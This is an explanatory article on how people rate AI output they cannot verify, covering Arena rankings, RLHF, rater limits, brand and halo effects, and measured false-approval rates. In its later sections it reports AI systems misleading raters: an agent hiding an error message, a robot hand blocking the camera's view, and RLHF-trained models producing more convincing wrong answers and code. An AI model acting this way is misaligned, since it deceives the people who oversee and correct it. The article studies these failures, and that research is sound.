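# How people rate AI output they cannot fully check, and what they rely on instead

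## What are raters asked to judge, and when can they not check it?

Developers of AI chatbots collect human judgements of what their systems write. Some raters are paid contractors, and others are volunteers who vote on public websites. Developers use the results to train new models, and the websites turn them into public rankings. In a common format, the pairwise comparison, a rater sees two outputs for the same request and picks the better one.

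Suppose a rater has a few minutes to compare two answers about which of two SUVs holds more luggage with the rear seats folded down. The rater has never sat in either car. Answer A correctly names the first car in two plain sentences. Answer B names the second and includes a neat table of both cars' dimensions. But one cell gives the first car's cargo space with the seats up, a much smaller figure, so the second car wrongly appears to hold more.

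People do miss this error. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) reports a randomized experiment in which some participants researched products with ordinary web search and others with a tool built on a large language model (LLM). For one SUV, the tool gave the seats-up figure. No participant who saw a wrong answer asked again about that car and dimension. The two groups rated their results about equally reliable, and the LLM group liked the experience more, with an average rating of 4.41 against 3.10. These participants saw one answer at a time. A second answer with a different figure might have put some of them on guard, but a rater who notices that two answers disagree still has to find out which one is right.

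### From a vote to a ranking

A rater who prefers the table might vote for answer B on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public website for comparing models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes the procedure. A visitor types any request, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before choosing a winner, calling a tie, or rejecting both answers with a fourth option, "both are bad". Only after the vote does the site reveal which models wrote the answers. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes count towards the official ranking only if they were cast while the models were anonymous. The site's founding paper, *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), explains that visitors compare pairs instead of giving marks out of ten because it is hard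 to hold a crowd of strangers to one grading standard, and easier to ask each of them which of two answers is better.

To get from votes to a ranking, the site uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Each chatbot has a score. If A's score is a and B's score is b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

With a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, the gap is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, so A should win 73 of every 100 decisive votes. Equal scores give 50, and a gap of 2 gives 88. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the prediction, so a score has meaning only relative to the other scores in the same ranking. The site works backwards from the recorded votes to find the set of scores that makes them most probable. With just two chatbots, the gap is the natural logarithm of wins divided by losses, so a result of 60 votes to 40 gives a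 gap of 0.41.

The formula does not account for whether the winning answer was correct. If 60 of 100 voters would choose A after checking everything, but 20 of those 60 overlook an error and choose B, the count becomes 40 to 60, the gap goes from 0.41 to −0.41, and the two chatbots swap places. Random votes don't systematically favor any chatbot, but they can still change a ranking. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) replaced 10% of 55,000 real Arena votes with random ones and tracked three models. One rose five places, one fell five places and one did not move. All three seldom appeared in the data, and a heavily sampled model would presumably move less.

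Voting "both are bad" involves a different judgment from the other three options. Chen and colleagues treat it as a threshold judgment, in which the voter rejects both answers if even the better one is unacceptable to them. They studied about 1.26 million votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. The stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. So people's verdicts on whether an answer was good enough drifted while their choice between two answers held steady, which is an advantage of comparing over scoring. Both kinds of verdict depend on the quality the voter perceives, which is not lowered by errors the voter overlooks.

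### From ratings to a trained model

Developers also use ratings to train models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the method into three steps.

1. Developers train a language model to follow requests, using examples of good answers.
2. People compare answers, and developers train a second model on their choices. This reward model takes a request and an answer and returns a single number, a prediction of how well people would rate it.
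3. The language model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

In the third step, the reward model scores answers to requests that none of the raters saw, and no person looks at those answers.

The second step also uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but a and b are now the reward model's scores for two answers. Training penalizes the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. If it gave answer B, which contains a table, a 73% chance of winning and the rater picked B, the penalty is 0.31; if it gave B a 27% chance, the penalty is 1.31, and training pushes up the score for such tables. The reward model receives the rater's choice but not the reason for it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating such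 choices as ground truth, since a rater may mistake a longer answer for a more helpful one or reward a wrong answer for sounding confident. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as a proxy whose raw score should not be read as an absolute measure of worth.

Outsiders often can't tell how much influence a given rating has. Google has said that its contractors' ratings help measure how well its systems work and do not directly affect its models. Arena, then called LMArena, told visitors that their votes had already changed how developers train models and which ones they release. RLHF is now only one part of training. Lambert describes it alongside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Human ratings therefore matter most for requests that no program can check, many of which are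 also hard for a person to check.

Paid raters get explicit instructions to judge accuracy. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that contractors working on OpenAI's ChatGPT read a real user's request, summarize what the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of answers. Their guide describes an excellent response as one that understands the user's intent, gives helpful and accurate assistance, and has a clear, natural and suitably warm style. Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete* adds that they compare four answers and give each a mark from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve). That mark covers both warmth, which raters can judge by reading the answer, and accuracy, which often depends on facts the answer doesn't include.

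### Why checking fails

Raters are sometimes asked to judge answers on subjects they do not know. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reprints a Guardian article for which Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former raters of Google's AI products. One had recently had to check the accuracy of answers on astrophysics and mathematics without knowing either subject. Raters could once skip such tasks. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reports that new guidance in December 2024 told them to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note about the rest. Google replied that this need not make its chatbot Gemini less accurate, because a rater without the expertise can still comment on things like formatting. That is a fair defence of the instruction, but it means that some ratings of an astrophysics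 answer assess its layout rather than its accuracy.

Hiring specialists helps up to a point. Palazzolo spoke to one expert for *OpenAI's Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers*. The expert used to find three or four linguistics tasks a week that OpenAI's o3 model could not do, but found it harder to write such questions once GPT-5 arrived in 2025. Writing a question that defeats a model differs from marking its answer, but both depend on knowing more than the model, and newer models have narrowed that advantage further.

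Raters who know enough to check a response may not have time to do it. Another rater in the article that Casilli reprinted had her time for each task cut from 30 minutes to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of around 500 words each. At 250 words a minute, two such responses take four minutes to read, which leaves eleven to verify every claim in both and fill in the form. Pay can add to the pressure. In bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a contractor describes a client that cut the time for each task and withheld payment for work that ran over. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) points out that payment per example gives raters a reason to cut corners. In Cox's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), one anonymous contractor describes either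 choosing at random or picking the worst answer on purpose. Nobody outside the companies knows how common such behaviour is.

Even a knowledgeable rater with plenty of time may see only part of what the AI did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts from the everyday case of a ChatGPT user who gives an answer a thumbs-up without having seen the web pages that ChatGPT drew on. In the paper's worked example, an AI agent tries to install graphics software. The installation fails in both of the runs that the rater compares, but in one run the agent redirects the error message so that it doesn't appear on the screen. The rater sees an error in only one of the two logs and prefers the log without it.

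Lang and colleagues model this by keeping the Bradley–Terry formula but changing its inputs. The scores a and b become the rater's estimates, which average the values of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is given what is visible. Suppose a working installation is worth 1 and a failed one 0, and the rater thinks a clean log means success four times out of five. The clean log is then worth 0.8 to the rater and the log with the error 0, so the rater picks the clean log about 69% of the time. A rater who saw everything would be indifferent. The rater in this model already reasons correctly from what is visible, so studying the same two logs more carefully would not help. The same problem occurs outside text. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged flat images of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot learned to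 put its hand between the viewer and the object, because in the images this looked the same as reaching for it.

Other requests have no agreed answer to check against. Zhao and colleagues collected chatbot answers to questions such as "How can the education system be improved?" and recruited four computer science students who were keen on the subject. The students had unlimited time and could ask for clarification. They rated the answers separately on thesis, organization, reasoning, perspectives and writing style, which should be easier than giving one overall verdict. Agreement, measured with Fleiss' kappa, ranged from about −12 to 27, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 100 is complete agreement. With four raters these figures are rough, but they are all low, and agreement this low makes it hard to tell a careless vote from an honest difference of taste. The researchers think such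 votes can still be informative, because if people split evenly between two models on questions like this, the models may be about equally good.

Raters can also disagree about a factual answer when nobody has decided what the answer is for. Hindustan Times' *Human gold standards are built, not given* describes a hypothetical chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the rules in it are right, while another fails it because a citizen who relied on it would miss the deadline. Some employers push raters to agree, but they can agree on a wrong verdict. Google's raters held meetings to reconcile their scores, and one told the Guardian that in practice the more domineering person bullied the other into changing their answers.

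### What a rater could ever find out

Economists classify qualities by whether and when buyers can judge them. *The Web economy* (2011) summarizes Phillip Nelson's distinction between search goods, whose attributes a buyer can discover before paying, and experience goods, whose attributes show only in use. His example of a search good was clothes, and his example of an experience good was milk. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence qualities, which the buyer cannot judge even after using the product. For example, a patient who recovers after an operation may never learn whether it was necessary.

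A chatbot's answer has qualities of all these kinds. A reader can see its length, formatting and tone at a glance. Someone has to try a recipe or a piece of code to find out whether it works. A person who follows advice to take a supplement may never learn whether the advice was sound, because if they stay healthy, they cannot tell what would have happened otherwise.

Which category a quality falls into depends on who is judging. The owner of the SUV will learn its true cargo space the first time they load it with furniture. The rater will never load the car, so unless they look the figure up, they have to take it on trust, which makes cargo space a credence quality for them. Contractors are nearly always in this position because they rate answers to other people's requests. Visitors to an arena ask their own questions, so they know better what they wanted, but they usually vote before they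 have acted on the answer.

The rater can look the figure up in the manufacturer's specification if answer B links to it. They have read the specification only if they opened the link and found the right line. They have checked the answer only if they then compared that line with the table and noticed that one figure is for seats up and the other for seats down. Casper and colleagues observe that a rater with full information but too little time or attention in effect has only partial information. They add that some outputs would take too much research to check in practice, even when the rater has access to everything needed.

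A recorded vote does not distinguish these cases. According to Chen and colleagues, Arena's public log records for each vote the two models, the verdict, a voter code, the time, the language, the number of turns, the lengths of the request and the answers, and some tags for the type of request. None of these fields shows whether the voter reached the end of the longer answer.

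## Why would a rater lean on a visible cue, and when is that reasonable?

A rater who cannot tell whether the cargo figure in answer B is right still has to give a rating. If the page showed that answer B came from a developer with a good reputation, the rater might decide based on that. Shoppers use brands in the same way, and economists have worked out when doing so serves them well.

### What a name is worth to a buyer

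Without names or something like them, a market can fail altogether. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, imagined used cars whose quality runs evenly from 0 to 2 and is known only to their owners. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer would value the same car at one and a half times that, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price of 1, only the owners of cars below 1 will sell. Those cars average 0.5 and are worth 0.75 to a buyer, so buyers won't pay 1. The same thing happens at every other price, so nobody trades.

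Akerlof counts brand names among the remedies, along with guarantees and licences. A brand gives buyers an idea of what quality to expect and a way to retaliate if they are disappointed, because they can stop buying it. He gives the example of chain restaurants, which in the United States are mostly on highways between cities. Travellers who don't know the local places get a better hamburger at a chain than at the average local restaurant. Local people can usually find somewhere they prefer, so the brand name is most useful to customers who are least able to judge for themselves.

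Nelson (1974), in *Advertising as Information*, reached a similar view. A shopper can see the style of a dress before paying, so a misleading advertisement for it gains the seller little. But a shopper can't judge a stomach remedy that way, and the maker of the least soothing one has every reason to call it the most soothing, so the slogan is worthless as information. Nelson argued that buyers learn instead from the fact that a brand advertises. Firms that give more value for their costs gain more by growing, and brands that people buy again gain more when people remember them, so heavy advertisers tend to be better buys. In one slight test, he looked at three issues of *Life* magazine from March 1972 and found six brands that claimed to be the largest of their kind and none that advertised a lower rank. This shows what advertisers thought would impress buyers, but it doesn't show that the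 largest brands were better.

Like the remedy's slogan, a confident tone in a chatbot's answer is weak evidence of quality, because a wrong answer can have it as easily as a right one. A developer's name is better evidence, provided that people who get bad answers find out and switch to another developer.

With credence qualities, buyers often don't find out how good the work was, even afterwards. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, used the example of repairs. Katyal and Kesari (2020), in *Trademark Search, Artificial Intelligence, and the Role of the Private Sector*, explain that the customer buys the diagnosis and the repair from the same firm. Buying them separately would guard against fraud, but it often costs more. Erlei and Meub (2024), in *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets*, say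 that customers who can't judge the work afterwards can do little to discipline whoever did it. They cite field experiments in which garages did too little work in about three-quarters of cases.

So reputation is a weaker guarantee where people most need it. It may still be somewhat informative, because a reputation earned on one task can be evidence about another. A developer can become known for computer code, which users can run, and raters may then trust its medical advice, which they cannot test. How much they should trust it depends on how closely skill at coding is related to skill at giving medical advice.

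### Close reading and shortcuts

The buyers in these theories calculate, whereas psychologists have studied how people respond to a message when they also know something about its source. Chaiken (1980) contrasts two views. On the systematic view, people weigh the arguments, and the source matters only by affecting whether they take in and accept those arguments. On the heuristic view, people may accept a conclusion because of who is behind it, without following or believing the arguments any better. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo made much the same distinction between a central route to persuasion, based on the arguments, and a peripheral route, based on cues such as the speaker's expertise. In both theories, people read closely when they care about the question and can follow it.

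Chaiken and Durairaj Maheswaran tested how the two kinds of processing combine in *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (1994). People read a message that was clearly strong, clearly weak or ambiguous, from a source of high or low credibility. When the task seemed unimportant, credibility alone determined their attitudes, even if the arguments were plainly weak. When the task seemed important, clear arguments could determine attitudes on their own. When the task seemed important but the arguments were ambiguous, people read them carefully, but the source's credibility affected how they interpreted them.

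Much rating work probably feels unimportant to the rater. A contractor with 15 minutes for two long answers, or a visitor who votes out of curiosity, rarely suffers from a wrong verdict. In a separate experiment, Maheswaran and Chaiken found that people with an unimportant task read carefully only when the message clashed with their expectations. If raters behave the same way, they would read carefully when a respected developer's model gives an absurd answer, but not when it gives a plausible wrong one, like the SUV table.

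Some psychologists doubt that persuasion involves two processes. *Persuasion by a Single Route* (Kruglanski and Thompson, 1999) argues for a single process, in which a speaker's expertise and argument are both evidence for a conclusion. On that view, a rater can compare the name on an output with its text, and it makes sense to ask how much weight each deserves.

### How much weight should the name get?

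Suppose a rater expects answers from developer X to score 7 on average and answers from developer Y to score 6. Single answers vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 1, so about two in three fall within a point of the average. The rater reads an answer and forms an impression of its quality. The impression is right on average, but any one impression is typically off by 2 points. These are made-up numbers for an illustration, and real raters do not do this sum in their heads. The best estimate of the answer's quality is a weighted average:

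estimate = w × expectation + (1 − w) × impression

w = noise² / (noise² + spread²)

Here the noise is 2 and the spread is 1, so w = 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. Suppose the rater sees the same text under each name, and it makes an impression of 6 both times. The estimate is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 6 = 6.8 under X's name and 6.0 under Y's, a difference of 0.8 points for identical text. If these points worked like Bradley–Terry scores, the copy under X's name would win 69% of the votes against the copy under Y's.

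For a rater who knows the subject well, the noise might be only 0.5. Then w = 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, the gap falls to 0.2 points, and X wins 55% of the votes. So if raters combine name and text in this way, label effects should shrink as the text becomes easier to judge. They should also shrink if a developer's answers are uneven, because the name is a poorer guide to any single answer. With a spread of 2 and a noise of 2, for example, w is 0.5.

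Reading answer B to the end makes a rater's judgement of its clarity less noisy, but not their judgement of its accuracy. The rater should therefore give the name as much weight as before when marking accuracy, until they consult the manufacturer's specification.

### When the name changes the reading

The sum assumes that a text makes the same impression under either name. The halo effect, in which a general impression of a person affects judgements of their particular traits, gives reason to doubt this. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed 118 students one of two videotaped interviews with the same Belgian instructor, who acted warm in one and cold in the other. On an 8-point scale, the students' liking for him averaged 5.48 in the warm version and 3.18 in the cold one. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance appealing, while most who saw the cold version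 found it irritating. His accent irritated about half of the first group and a large majority of the second.

Perhaps the teacher smiled more when he acted warm. To check, Nisbett and Wilson showed the tapes without sound to another 34 students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both versions. The silent tapes could not show whether he had softened his accent in the warm version. The questionnaire also asked students how they would feel about each trait if they took a course from him, and an accent may in fact irritate them more over a term with a teacher they dislike.

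When the researchers asked the students whether liking him had influenced their other ratings, most said it had not. Those who had seen the cold version tended to believe the reverse, that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. A rater's report that a developer's name made no difference is therefore weak evidence, which is a good reason to test for an effect by putting different names on the same text.

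Nisbett and Wilson distinguish a weak halo effect, which only fills gaps in what people know, from a strong one, which alters their judgement of things they can see for themselves. They cite a study of written work by Landy and Sigall, in which male students gave an essay much higher marks when they believed its writer was an attractive woman than when they believed she was unattractive, even though they could judge the essay itself. The difference was especially large when the essay was poor.

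In an earlier classroom experiment, a label affected some ratings much more than others. Kelley (1950), in *The Warm-Cold Variable in First Impressions of Persons*, gave 55 students a short note about a visiting instructor. The note called him "very warm" in 27 copies and "rather cold" in 28, and was otherwise the same. After he led a twenty-minute discussion, the "warm" group rated him as far more considerate (6.3 against 9.6, where a lower number is better) but hardly more intelligent (4.8 against 5.1). The groups also described the same behaviour differently. Several students in the "cold" group thought him intolerant, while several in the "warm" group thought him unyielding in principle.

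The note had much less effect when a trait was plain to see. Kelley used two instructors in different classes, and one was so visibly sure of his own worth that the note barely changed how modest students rated him. The note may also have affected how much students found out about the instructor, since 56% of the "warm" group joined the discussion, against 32% of the "cold" group. With so few students, that difference could be chance. If it is real, a rater who expects little of a developer might likewise stop reading early.

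To put a halo into the sum, let X's name add h points to the impression that the text makes. X's expected lead is 1 point, so the gap between identical texts becomes:

gap = w × 1 + (1 − w) × h

With h = 0.5, the gap is 0.9 when the text is hard to judge and 0.6 when it is easy. With h = 1, it is a full point in both cases. On this rival account, the name changes how the text reads, so reading more need not shrink the effect. Experiments that vary how much raters read can help decide between the two accounts, but only if the extra reading makes the answer easier to judge. If the label still affects ratings after a full reading, the cause could be a halo, or it could be that the rater still can't check the facts. Kelley also suggested, but did not test, that a person who departs too far from the label might be judged by contrast with it. A famous developer's blunder would then lower its rating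 more than the same blunder would lower an unknown developer's.

### When is leaning on a cue a mistake?

Someone choosing which answer to act on wants the best estimate available, and that estimate should take the developer's name into account if the name is true. With a noise of 2, a reader who takes the impression at face value is typically off by 2 points, and the weighted estimate cuts that error to about 0.89. Most of the improvement comes from giving a noisy impression less weight, because a reader who knew only that half of the answers came from each developer could reduce the error to about 0.98 without seeing any name.

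Other labels can help users far more. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) set up experimental markets in which customers chose among human experts to solve a problem. The experts could let a language model set their prices and choose their treatments, and could pick the model's objective. When customers could see these objectives, experts whose models considered other people's interests won business from self-interested experts, and the market became much more efficient. This gain disappeared when the objectives were hidden. Erlei notes that some regulation may be necessary outside the laboratory before customers can trust such disclosures.

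A user may give a name too much weight because the expectation behind it is out of date or was never right. A halo is a mistake even when the expectation is correct, because the name counts twice, once as an expectation and again in the user's impression of the text. With h = 0.5 and a text that is hard to judge, ratings of identical answers under different names differ by 0.9 points, when the evidence supports a difference of only 0.8.

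Even the correct weight of 0.8 on the developer's name contaminates a measurement of one particular answer, because whoever collects the ratings can look up the developer and wants to learn what the text adds. Suppose that 100 raters judge one text without knowing who made it, and that their misreadings are independent. Each impression is typically off by 2 points, but the average is off by only about 0.2. If the raters know the name and share the same expectation, averaging does not reduce the 0.8-point gap. Relying on the name also shrinks real differences between answers in the ratings. At a weight of 0.8, an answer that is a full point better than the developer's usual work is rated only 0.2 points higher on average.

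Akerlof described the same problem in markets where buyers judge each item by the average quality of its group. Most of the reward for good quality goes to the group, so a single seller has little reason to supply good items. A little-known developer with an excellent new model would be in that seller's position until its reputation caught up, and a ranking based on votes influenced by reputation would delay that. Arena guards against this by counting only votes on anonymous models towards its official ranking, but raters can still rely on cues in the text itself.

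A rating influenced by the source's name is harder to trace in training, because the reward model usually isn't given the name. If raters preferred X's answers partly because they were X's, the reward model learns to give higher scores to any answer that shares whatever sets X's texts apart, perhaps a habit of opening with a summary.

A cue inside the text can mislead training even if it is a good guide at the time of rating. If longer answers have been better on average, a rater who relies on length will guess fairly well which of two answers is better. But the reward model then learns to score length highly, and the language model can add paragraphs without adding whatever made the longer answers better. Nelson's heavy advertisers tended to be better buys partly because advertising paid best for brands that customers bought again, but the extra paragraphs raise the score whether or not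 any user finds them worth reading.

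## How often do raters approve wrong output, and does training on their ratings make it worse?

Relying on length or a brand name would do little harm if raters still caught the errors. To measure whether they do, researchers need outputs that have already been checked by a slower method, such as having people read them with no time limit or running many tests. The result of that check is called the gold label. The false approval rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters accept as right. If raters see 50 wrong answers and accept 20 of them, the rate is 40%.

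### The errors that raters miss

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group of paid raters marked each text for ten kinds of error, from bad grammar to false statements. A different group gave each text an overall mark from 1 to 5, using whatever standards they thought important. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall mark. Refusing to answer lowered it most. False statements and inconsistency (misreporting information in the request) lowered it much less.

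The raters who gave overall marks may have noticed these errors and not minded, or may have missed them. There is a hint in the attention checks, where some texts were answers to a different request. Those texts deserved low marks for relevance but not for factual accuracy, because the request doesn't affect whether a statement is true. Raters marked them down for accuracy anyway, and for contradicting themselves. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form an early opinion of a text and then find errors to match it, much as the students who disliked the cold instructor also disliked his accent.

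A second experiment tested whether an assertive tone hides errors. The researchers told the models, in instructions hidden from the raters, to write either as if they knew the topic very well or as if they were unsure of it. They also checked 300 texts for each kind of error themselves, as a stand-in for known correct labels. The paid raters found fewer factual errors and inconsistencies than the researchers did. Compared with ordinary texts, this shortfall was larger for assertive texts and smaller for cautious ones. The raters reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

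These checks are weaker than gold labels because the checkers knew what the experiment was testing. Still, the raters' mistakes varied with the tone of the text, which random carelessness would not explain.

Hosking and colleagues also wondered whether RLHF makes models more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same rated quality. But the two models differ in many other ways, so a better test would compare the same model before and after RLHF.

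### One model before and after RLHF

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, made that comparison on two tasks.

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. The model chose one of two answers and argued for it. The rater saw the passage, the question, both answers and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which would take about fifteen minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so raters did not have time to read the whole passage. The answers treated as correct came from three to five people who had answered each question with no time limit.

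The programming task used APPS, a set of difficult coding problems. Raters had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it and write tests for it. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem, an average of 34 per problem.

The raters were better than a random crowd. For the reading task, the researchers hired 45 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and kept the 35 who did well enough in a training round. For the programming task, they hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering, and kept 10. Raters earned $3 for a correct reading verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. For a programming verdict given with full confidence, they earned $9 if it was right and $1 if it was wrong.

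The raters judged outputs for 250 questions in each task. They did not know which version of the model had produced an output, and nobody saw the same question twice. The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, the researchers ran RLHF twice, with one reward model trained on people's verdicts about similar arguments and another trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programming task, they did not have enough human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. Raters in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. The two-test reward correlated with those raters' verdicts almost as well as the verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 against 0.63).

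RLHF hardly changed how often the models were right, but it made them more convincing:

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval of all outputs | Raters' verdicts that were wrong | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

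The paper's summary says the false approval rate rose by 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming. These figures are percentage points, and the relative increases were 59% and 62%. Even before RLHF, these paid and screened raters accepted between 30% and 47% of wrong outputs. After one of the reading runs, they did worse than random guessing.

Wen and colleagues calculated the false approval rate only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. This makes the comparison fair, but it probably leaves only about 100 questions per task, so the true increases could easily be ten points larger or smaller. They also counted "unsure" verdicts as rejections. If raters had been forced to choose, they would have approved some of those answers.

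Raters seem to have tried at least as hard with the trained models. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the models were trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). The error rate rose after training for most raters, not just a few gullible ones. It rose for 71% and 76% of raters in the two reading runs, and for 90% in programming, though the programming result is statistically borderline because there were only ten raters.

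Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves, and the evidence it invented was sometimes irrelevant. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence looked more convincing. The wrong programs became harder to read and more often passed the few tests that raters wrote.

The researchers also trained models with the gold label as the reward, to test whether reinforcement learning itself caused the problem. Correctness improved, and the false approval rate rose much less than it did with the imperfect rewards. On the reading task, raters often found these models' explanations unconvincing and chose "unsure". The problem therefore seems to come from rewarding something other than correctness.

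### Was the training realistic?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead people. But they doubt that the original paper's experiment shows how much models act on that incentive under ordinary training.

Chandna and colleagues reran the reading experiment with the original code and found two problems. The reward model saw the question, the two answers and the argument, but never the passage, so it could score only how plausible the argument sounded, not whether the answer was right. The language model did not see the whole passage either, because the code cut it off after about 480 tokens. When they checked the shortened passages with OpenAI's GPT-4o, it judged that 86% to 88% of them lacked the information needed to settle the question. Under these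 conditions, a model can learn to argue better but can hardly learn to be right more often. In the reruns, the trained model chose either "A" almost every time or "B" almost every time.

They then gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, which accepts longer texts, and let it reason before answering. After RLHF with the reward model based on Arena votes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had stayed at about 50%. When they shortened the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result may also have depended on the older model or its prompts.

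Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had limited the information deliberately, to reflect how little human evaluators can take in. Their paper does not mention this choice. The limit is a reasonable way to represent the raters, who cannot read the passage in three minutes either. It is harder to defend for the language model, because a developer would normally let a model read the text it has to answer questions about.

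The programming experiment has a milder version of the same problem. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and the limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that training or any of the work with human raters.

Part of the original result still holds. The false approval rates before RLHF do not depend on the disputed training, and real people did approve more of the wrong outputs produced after it. But a developer who gave the models enough information might not see the same rise. The repaired model was still wrong 28% of the time, and we can't infer from its better accuracy how convincing those wrong answers were.

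If training had raised the repaired model's false approval rate as much as it did in the original experiment, from 46.7% to 70.2%, users would still see slightly fewer approved errors. Before training, 51 of every 100 answers would be wrong, and raters would accept about 24 of them. After training, 28 would be wrong, and raters would accept about 20. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* found a worse result, with errors remaining as common and becoming more convincing.

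Researchers therefore need to say whether they are reporting the false approval rate, which is the share of wrong answers that raters approve, or the share of approved answers that are wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports the second, which it calls false trust. If raters approve 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, false trust is 33% when half of the answers are wrong, but only about 5% when a tenth are. The experimenter often decides how many answers are wrong. The share was half in that study, while *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) set it at 30% for a task in which people checked facts that an AI had extracted from science news. Low false trust may therefore mean only that few of the answers were wrong, even if raters approved many of those.

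*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides less direct evidence about training. It compared models before and after RLHF and found that more than 80% of the trained models' responses got the evaluator's top mark, well above the level before training. Misleading language also became more common. On questions about politics, for example, vague "weasel words" rose by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by about 6.1%. A response can contain empty rhetoric and still reach the right conclusion, so these figures do not measure how many wrong answers raters would accept.

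### What happens with newer models?

Recent measurements with gold labels are few, and they differ too much in method to give a single figure for today's models.

In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), students who were studying digital circuits judged answers by versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini to questions on the subject. On seven of the questions, no model matched the official solution, yet the students called a wrong answer correct in 68% of their judgements. They had to say which model had answered correctly, which may have suggested to them that one had.

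Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied what people learn from an AI adviser's track record. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, each with two possible answers. In the first experiment they got 49% right, about what guessing would give. They then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to give false information. The model was right on all of the first four questions for some participants, on two for others, and on none for others.

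In that experiment, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and the always-wrong adviser lost influence over time. When it disagreed with participants, it persuaded them 56% of the time on the first question and 35% on the fourth. For the fifth question, the researchers chose one that the participant had been unsure about, and the adviser still succeeded 61% of the time after four wrong answers. Unsure people change their minds easily, and the researchers put the rate of switching by chance at about 40%, so the adviser's influence explains only part of the 61%.

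Without feedback, people could no longer use the adviser's record to judge its advice. A consistently wrong adviser persuaded them 48% of the time and a consistently right one 38%. Raters usually get no feedback either, so a mistake does not make them more careful with the next answer. But Jones and colleagues tested a model instructed to persuade, on questions they had chosen because people found them hard. An ordinary chatbot might be less convincing when it is wrong.

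The results on medical advice conflict. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, 300 people rated answers to medical questions, some written by doctors and some by a language model. Physicians had sorted the model's answers into accurate and inaccurate ones. Participants rated the inaccurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers. In *But it sounded confident*, participants often spotted inaccurate advice, and accuracy affected their trust more than anything else the researchers varied. People may know enough about some symptoms to reject bad advice about them.

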